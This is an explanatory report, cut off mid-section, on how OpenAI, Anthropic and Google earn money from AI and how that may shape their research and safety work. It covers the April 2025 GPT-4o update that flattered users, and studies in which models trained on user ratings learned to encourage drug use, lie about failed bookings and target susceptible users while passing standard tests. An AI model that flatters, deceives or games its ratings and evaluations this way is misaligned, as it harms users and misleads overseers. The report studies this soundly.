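# Consumer, Business and Built-In: How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Earn Money from AI, and What It Does to Their Research and Safety Work

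## How the three labs earn money, and why the source might matter

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies that train large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. People in the field call such companies labs, even Google, where the research is one part of a much larger business. Training and running these models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and the three labs get the money from different sources.

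OpenAI grew through a chat app for the public. This is a consumer-led strategy, which means earning mainly from individuals, through app subscriptions or in-app advertising. Anthropic has an enterprise-and-API-led strategy and earns mainly from organisations and software developers. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software call a lab's model, and the customer usually pays by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. Google added its models to products that people already used, above all its search engine, which advertising had long funded.

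Where a lab's money comes from could affect what it researches, how hard it tries to keep people using its products, and which safety work it funds. Safety work is the testing, training and monitoring meant to stop models from harming their users, helping criminals or acting against their makers' intentions. A lab that depends on the public's attention has a reason to make its model pleasant to talk to, while a lab that depends on corporate contracts has a reason to make its model dependable at work. A lab may not act on these incentives, and the main difficulty is telling whether it does.

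### How each business began

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. Its first commercial product was a paid API to GPT-3, then its largest model, which it opened in June 2020 so that developers could build their own products on it. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put GPT-3's earnings at tens of millions of dollars a year at most.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days and 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues in *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*, a comparison of AI apps by scholars of business, law and computer science. A $20 monthly subscription followed in early 2023. According to You and Bye, ChatGPT and the later GPT-4 model raised OpenAI's annual revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion. OpenAI had already been selling API access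 for more than two years when ChatGPT came out, and it became a consumer business because so many people used ChatGPT. This is slight evidence against the view that the consumer strategy expressed the founders' beliefs.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company released Claude in March 2023 and sold access mostly to businesses that wanted to build the model into their own software. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Much of the later growth came from coding agents, which are models that carry out coding tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. You and Bye suggest that Anthropic's coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

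Claude also has a chat app and individual subscribers, but the app is small. Cohen and colleagues estimate that about 2.5 million people a day used it on their phones in December 2025, compared with more than 390 million for ChatGPT. Claude's users paid more, an average of about $27.75 a year each, compared with about $9 for ChatGPT's. The researchers attribute this to professionals who wanted help with code and documents, while ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of free users pulled its average down. Their data come from app stores and leave out business contracts and the API, so the figures describe the part of Anthropic's business that matters least to it.

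Google already had a research lead and an advertising business to protect when it entered the chatbot market. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design behind all three labs' models, in 2017. Google released a chatbot called Bard in March 2023 in response to ChatGPT, renamed it Gemini the next year, and put the same family of models into Search, the Chrome browser and its Workspace office programs. Cohen and colleagues note that advertising brought in more than $260 billion of Google's $350 billion revenue in 2024, while the Gemini app earned about 60 cents per user per year, and they call the app a loss leader. When someone asks ChatGPT for a nearby restaurant instead of searching on Google, Google loses the chance to show an advertisement and to learn what that person wanted. If Gemini keeps even a small fraction of such questions on Google's own pages, it can be worth more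 than any subscription. This is an inference by outsiders from Google's accounts, not Google's own statement of its motives.

### The figures for late 2026

Headlines about these companies mostly quote annualized revenue, also called the run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is far higher than its revenue in any full year so far. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion in 2025, according to You and Bye, but its actual revenue that year was $4.6 billion. Revenue for a completed quarter is a more reliable measure.

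OpenAI took in $10 billion from July to September 2026, up from $6.7 billion in the previous quarter. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, based on documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Journal's report. OpenAI's costs for the quarter were therefore at least $23.5 billion.

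Anthropic's revenue for the same three months was $16.96 billion, and its operating loss was $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes these figures from the prospectus for the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, and so at high prices, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' gifts to charity. Without the donation-matching charges and share-based pay, it made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Some headlines gave a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, and has almost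 nothing to do with how the business runs.

Anthropic's figures are better sourced than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported its figures in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, though the quarter was unaudited. OpenAI was still a private company, and its results reached the press through unnamed people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) noted that OpenAI declined to comment.

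OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users by the end of September, and businesses and consumers each brought in about half its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the business share at more than half. Anthropic earned about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, from customers who paid by usage, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

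| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of the chat app on phones, December 2025 | More than 390 million | About 2.5 million | More than 60 million | Cohen and colleagues |
| Paying customers, September 2026 | More than 100 million paying users | More than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, besides smaller ones | No comparable count | 金融界; Rijo |
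| Revenue | $10.0 billion, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion, July to September 2026 | $350 billion, whole company, all of 2024 | Dina; Rijo; Cohen and colleagues |
| Profit or loss | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | Operating loss of $0.6 billion; adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue | Profitable advertising business; Gemini app a loss leader | Dina; Nolan; Cohen and colleagues |
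| Where the revenue comes from | About half businesses, half consumers | About 80% metered use, January to June 2026 | More than $260 billion from advertising in 2024 | 金融界; Kahn; Cohen and colleagues |

Google's column covers an earlier and longer period and includes everything the company sells, from advertisements to cloud storage. It shows the size of the business behind Gemini but not how much Gemini earns.

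The splits in the bottom row aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI divides its revenue by customer and Anthropic by method of payment. Kahn contrasts the "enterprise customers" who pay for what they use with "individual subscriptions", which conflates who the customer is with how they pay. A law firm that buys forty seats on a team plan pays a subscription, and a student who builds a hobby project on the API pays by the token. The other fifth of Anthropic's revenue is therefore not the same as consumer revenue. A ChatGPT seat that an employer pays for falls in OpenAI's business half, although the fee may be flat. Business users can also bring in little revenue. People who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

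The revenue totals are also hard to compare because the labs count sales through partners differently. Suppose a company buys $100 of model use through a cloud provider such as Amazon instead of directly from the lab, and the provider keeps a hypothetical $20. Under gross accounting, the lab records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense. Under net accounting, it records $80 of revenue. The lab keeps $80 either way. Anthropic uses gross accounting, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and has to deliver the product.

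In September 2026 several outlets, including Mills's own, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. That figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. In October the reported figure became $50 billion, though OpenAI had not lost any sales.

The method makes a large difference for Anthropic, because nearly half its revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Multiplying OpenAI's $10 billion quarter by 70/50 to correct for this gives roughly $14 billion, still below Anthropic's $17 billion. Subtracting the cloud companies' share from Anthropic's revenue instead would bring it down to OpenAI's $10 billion only if those companies kept more than four fifths of everything they sold for Anthropic.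 Anthropic's lead in that quarter was therefore very probably real, but smaller than the raw totals suggest.

### Four ways revenue could influence a lab

Three labs are a poor sample for judging how the source of revenue affects conduct. They also differ in age, size, founders and legal form, and any of these could explain a difference in how they behave. The labs also chose how to earn money, and people with strong views about AI may pick customers who suit those views. In that case, their views would explain both the revenue and the behaviour.

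The case that Anthropic acts on its convictions rests partly on its legal structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. This structure gives a small group the power to put safety ahead of sales, but they could use the same votes to put sales first.

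Law and competition are the other rival explanations. A statute or court judgment can force the same safeguard on a lab whatever its customers want, and labs copy one another's products and prices, so a change within one lab is better evidence than a difference between two. OpenAI's sources of revenue changed while Sam Altman remained in charge. It began showing advertisements in February 2026, and in August its finance chief told investors that businesses had overtaken consumers as a source of revenue.

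A lab's source of revenue could affect its models through the feedback used in training. After a model has learned from text, labs train it further with a reward signal, which scores some answers higher than others. The scores can come from hired raters, other models, automatic checks such as whether a program runs, or users who click a thumbs-up. A lab with hundreds of millions of daily users has much more user feedback than a lab that sells through an API, because API answers go to the customer's software and business contracts commonly keep the customer's material out of training. If people rate flattering answers higher, a consumer lab could train its model into sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

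A lab could provide good evidence that consumer revenue encourages flattery by reporting that flattery rose measurably after it added users' ratings to the reward signal and went away after it removed them. But hired raters may also like agreeable answers, and if a lab with few consumers produced an equally flattering model, the revenue explanation would be much weaker. Business revenue could also distort feedback. A model rewarded for passing a customer's software tests may learn to pass them without doing what the customer wanted.

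A lab also has reason to work on the abilities that sell. ChatGPT offers images, voice and video, while Claude has stayed closer to code, documents and long reasoning. Cohen and colleagues read this as each lab serving the people who pay it. Anthropic's prospectus goes further, describing a future in which millions of autonomous collaborators work on assignments that last for weeks, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Evidence that sales drove the research would include staff and computing power moving towards an ability after the sales figures came in, and abilities that nobody pays for falling behind.

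Coding is a bad test of whether a lab's source of revenue shapes its research, because labs have other reasons to build coding models. A computer can check whether a program works, which makes code convenient for training models, whoever the customers are. Labs also use coding models to speed up their own research. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. Founders who expected AI to do AI research would have built strong coding models even without customers. Once one lab's coding agents sell, the others have a competitive reason to follow. The order of events would help settle the question, because revenue cannot have been the original cause if a lab invested heavily in code before code earned much.

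How much an AI failure costs a lab depends partly on which product fails. When a company's AI agent deletes files or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), it harms a paying customer who may sue or cancel. Franzen notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns of legal obligations, security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover. When a chatbot gives a lonely person bad advice, the effect on revenue is less direct. Cohen and colleagues estimate that over 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay, so losing one of them costs OpenAI nothing directly, though lawsuits and bad publicity may cost it a good deal. For Google, a foolish answer in Search could damage the product that earns its advertising money.

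If revenue determines safety spending, labs should spend most where these losses would be largest. One would expect a company that sells agents to measure prompt injection carefully and publish the results, because corporate buyers ask for them. Legal liability complicates the comparison, because a court can make a failure expensive even if no customer would have left over it. A better test is spending on dangers that no customer pays a lab to prevent, such as a stranger using the model to help make a biological weapon, or a future model working against its makers. A lab that spends heavily on those is probably motivated by conviction or law, though revenue could also be a motive, since a disaster would ruin the business.

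Finally, a large customer can put pressure on a lab by threatening to leave, whereas an individual who cancels a $20 subscription has no bargaining power. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, and Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The clearest evidence that this pressure works would be a lab relaxing a rule after a particular customer objected. Keeping the rule and losing the contract would be evidence against it. Cases involving governments are harder to interpret because governments can also regulate, so a lab that gives way may fear regulation more than the lost sale.

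Pressure of this sort also comes from employees. According to Nolan's account of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that employees who had joined for its safety mission might become discouraged or resign if they felt the company no longer lived up to its values. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic loses revenue if it enforces those rules, but it could lose employees if it doesn't.

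### What extra use is worth

Engagement means how often and how long people use a product. Simple arithmetic shows that a consumer business does not necessarily want as much of it as possible, and that a company that sells to businesses has reason to care about it. The prices here are illustrative, not any particular lab's. Suppose each chat message costs the seller 0.1 cent to serve, and a user sends 500 more messages a month than before. Suppose also that a company gives an agent 20 more tasks, and that in each task the model reads 1 million tokens at $2 per million and writes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million.

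| How the customer pays | Extra use | Extra income | Cost of serving | What the seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly fee | 500 messages | None | $0.50 | A loss of $0.50 |
| Advertising: one message in ten carries an ad worth 3 cents | 500 messages | 50 ads, $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Metered use | 20 agent tasks | 20 × ($2 + $1) = $60 | Not deducted | $60 before costs |

The flat-fee seller loses money on each extra message, but it still benefits from engagement that makes customers more likely to renew. At $20 a month, the extra 50 cents in the cost of heavier use pays for itself if that use makes the customer about 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay for another month. The seller therefore gains when customers form a habit or feel that the product would be hard to give up, but not when someone who was going to renew anyway has longer conversations.

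Advertising can make extra use profitable. Ten messages cost one cent to serve and carry one ad, so if each ad earns more than a cent, the seller profits from every further ten messages. The seller therefore gains from keeping users for as long as they are willing to stay. Advertising was still a small part of OpenAI's income in 2026. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year in August, about a fiftieth of the $50 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported soon afterwards.

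Metered use brings in far more per customer. Even if serving the 20 tasks cost half their price, $30 would remain, and the seller with advertisements would need 15,000 extra messages to match it. A month of one person's chatting and a batch of office work are unlike things, but comparing them shows the difference in scale. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where income rises as customers deploy more agents, the agents take more steps and each task uses more tokens. Flat fees are poorly suited to agents, because a subscriber who paid $20 and ran those 20 tasks would cost the seller $30 on the same assumption. The analyst Morningstar interviewed expected subscriptions to disappear.

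Even among consumers, people who use a product more often don't necessarily pay more for it. According to Cohen and colleagues, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly mobile users opened the app on an average day in December 2025, compared with 19.5% of Claude's, but Claude earned about three times as much per daily user. A lab whose users return less often may therefore still have a commercial interest in more use. Flat fees give a lab a reason to keep customers subscribed, advertising gives it a reason to increase the time they spend on the product, and charging by usage gives it a reason to get them to delegate more work.

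Customers who pay by usage see a bill, which gives them a reason to limit their use that people using a free, ad-funded chatbot don't have. Some organisations have already cut back because of the cost of tokens, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Sellers respond by making work cheaper. Rijo reports that Anthropic's prospectus credits Claude Opus 5.5 with cutting customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. According to Nolan, lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

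This restraint limits cost, however, not risk. When tasks become cheaper, companies have a reason to delegate more of them, which leaves more output to check. Franzen notes that Anthropic itself warns that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with its agents. The company's revenue grows with the amount of work those agents do.

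## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI added a score based on users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The resulting update flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's customers and leaders stayed the same while its model changed, so differences between labs can't explain the flattery.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

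OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, describes how the company made them. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in a single model. That model first learned to imitate good answers from people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to give answers that scored well on several reward signals. The signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

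The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

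An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval carries 30% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery. Neither post-mortem gives the real weights.

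OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly checked whether a malicious user could get dangerous help. No test that counted towards the release decision measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

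OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested several candidates this way, and one that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how much more likely.

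OpenAI therefore relied on user approval both to train the model and to choose which version to release. If people rate flattering answers higher, a flattering model will pass a test that relies on the same kind of ratings.

The remaining check was a hands-on trial by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI writes that some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that this team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. In both accounts, the company released the model because users in the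 A/B test had liked it.

### The release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

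By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as GG, from late March. Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it anyway because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was then the default for months, during which some users had mental health crises that later led to lawsuits.

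The new reward signal based on users' ratings can't have been the only cause of the flattery, because GG, the version of GPT-4o before the April update, was already too agreeable. The signal may have added to an existing pressure, since OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how it shapes its models. OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so the rollback didn't isolate the signal's effect, and neither post-mortem reports a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated blamed the ratings and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The teams had seen the data, but their conclusion is an informed judgement, not the result of a controlled test.

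OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't promise to stop training on users' ratings.

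### What happens when models train on ratings

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. They then collected conversations, trained the model on the best and worst ones, and repeated the process with the new model.

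Researchers built four settings in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. In another, the chatbot failed to book a ticket and the user couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice on risky choices and questions about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

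The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from cues in what it read about them and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% proper advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training. Average user ratings would also miss this kind of harm, and might even improve, because the users the model harms give it good ratings.

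The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data made little difference, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

These experiments show what training on ratings can do, but not how often it happens in real products. The researchers designed the settings so that harmful behavior would get higher ratings, and they chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-4o's April update was also easier to notice than the behavior in the experiments, which is why OpenAI heard about it within two days. A version that flattered only susceptible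 people could have done as well in the A/B test and drawn far fewer complaints.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

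The models had a 47% endorsement rate on 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. That rate counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, and the median model gave such answers to just 1,432 of the statements, so it doesn't mean that the models endorsed nearly half of all the harmful plans. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that they tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. That version already sided with people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, months before OpenAI's April update.

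Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

| Effect of the flattering answer, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Live chat, 800 people |
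|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. The experiment with 801 people, new in the 2026 version, is a partial replication. It also varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI, which made no significant difference to how far flattery swayed them.

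The comparison probably exaggerates the commercial reward for flattery. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and no group got a neutral chatbot. The 13% is therefore the gap between approval and condemnation, and a lab choosing between two polite models would face a smaller gap. Participants also only stated an intention, whereas OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people really came back. HH differed from other versions in many ways besides flattery, but the experiment tested flattery more directly, so the two results support each other.

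### Flattery without consumer revenue

A lab doesn't need consumer revenue to produce a sycophantic model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found all five sycophantic. In one test the researchers asked a factual question and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test the user suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-4 resisted best, even though OpenAI had the huge consumer app.

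To find a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset called HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

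P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters appear to give that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

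Even so, the preference carried over into Anthropic's training. The company trained Claude 2 with a preference model, which predicts what raters would like. When a user stated a misconception, the preference model scored a persuasive, flattering answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored above flattery, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but others were present before it began, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

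Sycophancy is also common in models that earn no subscription revenue. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The other four included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Newer work suggests that it matters who rates the answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (October 2026), compared three collections of human preferences. It separated cases where the user was right, and agreement was appropriate, from cases that called for a correction. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one.

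| Dataset | Who chose the answers | All claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore doubt that models learn flattery from human feedback simply because people like agreement. But of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like people who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT, and they favoured agreement most where a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Crowdworkers showed much less of this. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, so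 differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still some evidence that feedback from a consumer product is riskier than feedback from hired raters.

Labs can also introduce flattery without using human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose written criteria stressed values such as supportiveness. For supportiveness, the judge's instructions were to reward answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, models whose judges stressed such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. A lab that aims for a warm and supportive product can therefore make it somewhat more sycophantic.

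A chatbot's stored memories of a user can also make it more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen this in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus. Companies that make consumer apps have a particular reason to include memory, because a chatbot that remembers its users is more useful to them and harder to leave.

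The newer Claude models rarely agreed inappropriately in these tests, with or without a profile. Anthropic was selling mainly to businesses both in 2023, when Claude 1.3 gave way on almost every question, and in 2026, so its type of customer can't explain the improvement. Better training is a likelier explanation. The tests were different, so they can't show exactly how much the models improved. OpenAI also made progress while it was still mainly a consumer business. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o. A lab with either source of revenue can reduce sycophancy if it measures the problem and is willing to release a model that some users like less.

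### Daily return and time spent

Consumer revenue is more relevant to OpenAI's decision to release HH than to the origin of the flattery. Raters' preferences can explain why a model learns to flatter, but not why a company would choose the most flattering candidate despite its own testers' doubts. One of the measures on which HH did well was whether users came back daily. That mattered a great deal to ChatGPT in April 2025, when it depended on subscriptions and did not yet carry advertisements.

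Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to start recording how often people used the product. The decision was controversial among colleagues who cared about impressive demonstrations and saw no reason to count users. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. ChatGPT's popularity had changed what OpenAI measured, and the April update did well on those measures, but the company soon had to withdraw it.

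It is unclear whether OpenAI released HH because of the return figures. Users also preferred HH's answers in direct comparisons, and OpenAI might have released it on that basis alone. Users may have returned because of HH's better memory or other improvements rather than its flattery. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, giving up whatever extra use it had brought, though by then the flattery had become a public embarrassment.

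On 4 August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also said that it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. On the same day it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company that wanted to maximise time spent would be unlikely to add these, although a reminder that users can dismiss with one click does little to reduce that time.

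The Times's reporting shows that OpenAI kept pursuing frequent use, but not that it set targets for time spent. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

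That target counts people rather than minutes, so it is compatible with the August statement. But the statement gives little protection against another version like HH, which won its A/B test partly because people came back to it every day. Return rates don't show whether people come back for useful help or for praise. OpenAI's safeguards are the sycophancy tests it added after April and its promise to let them block a release even when the usage figures look good.

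## Emotional reliance on ChatGPT and the safety work that followed

Some of ChatGPT's daily users want company or comfort, and a few are in a mental health crisis. OpenAI studied emotional use in early 2025, months before families began to sue it over users' suicides. It introduced most of its safeguards after the lawsuits started.

### The two studies of 2025

OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on two linked studies. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so averages across all users would hide most of the problem.

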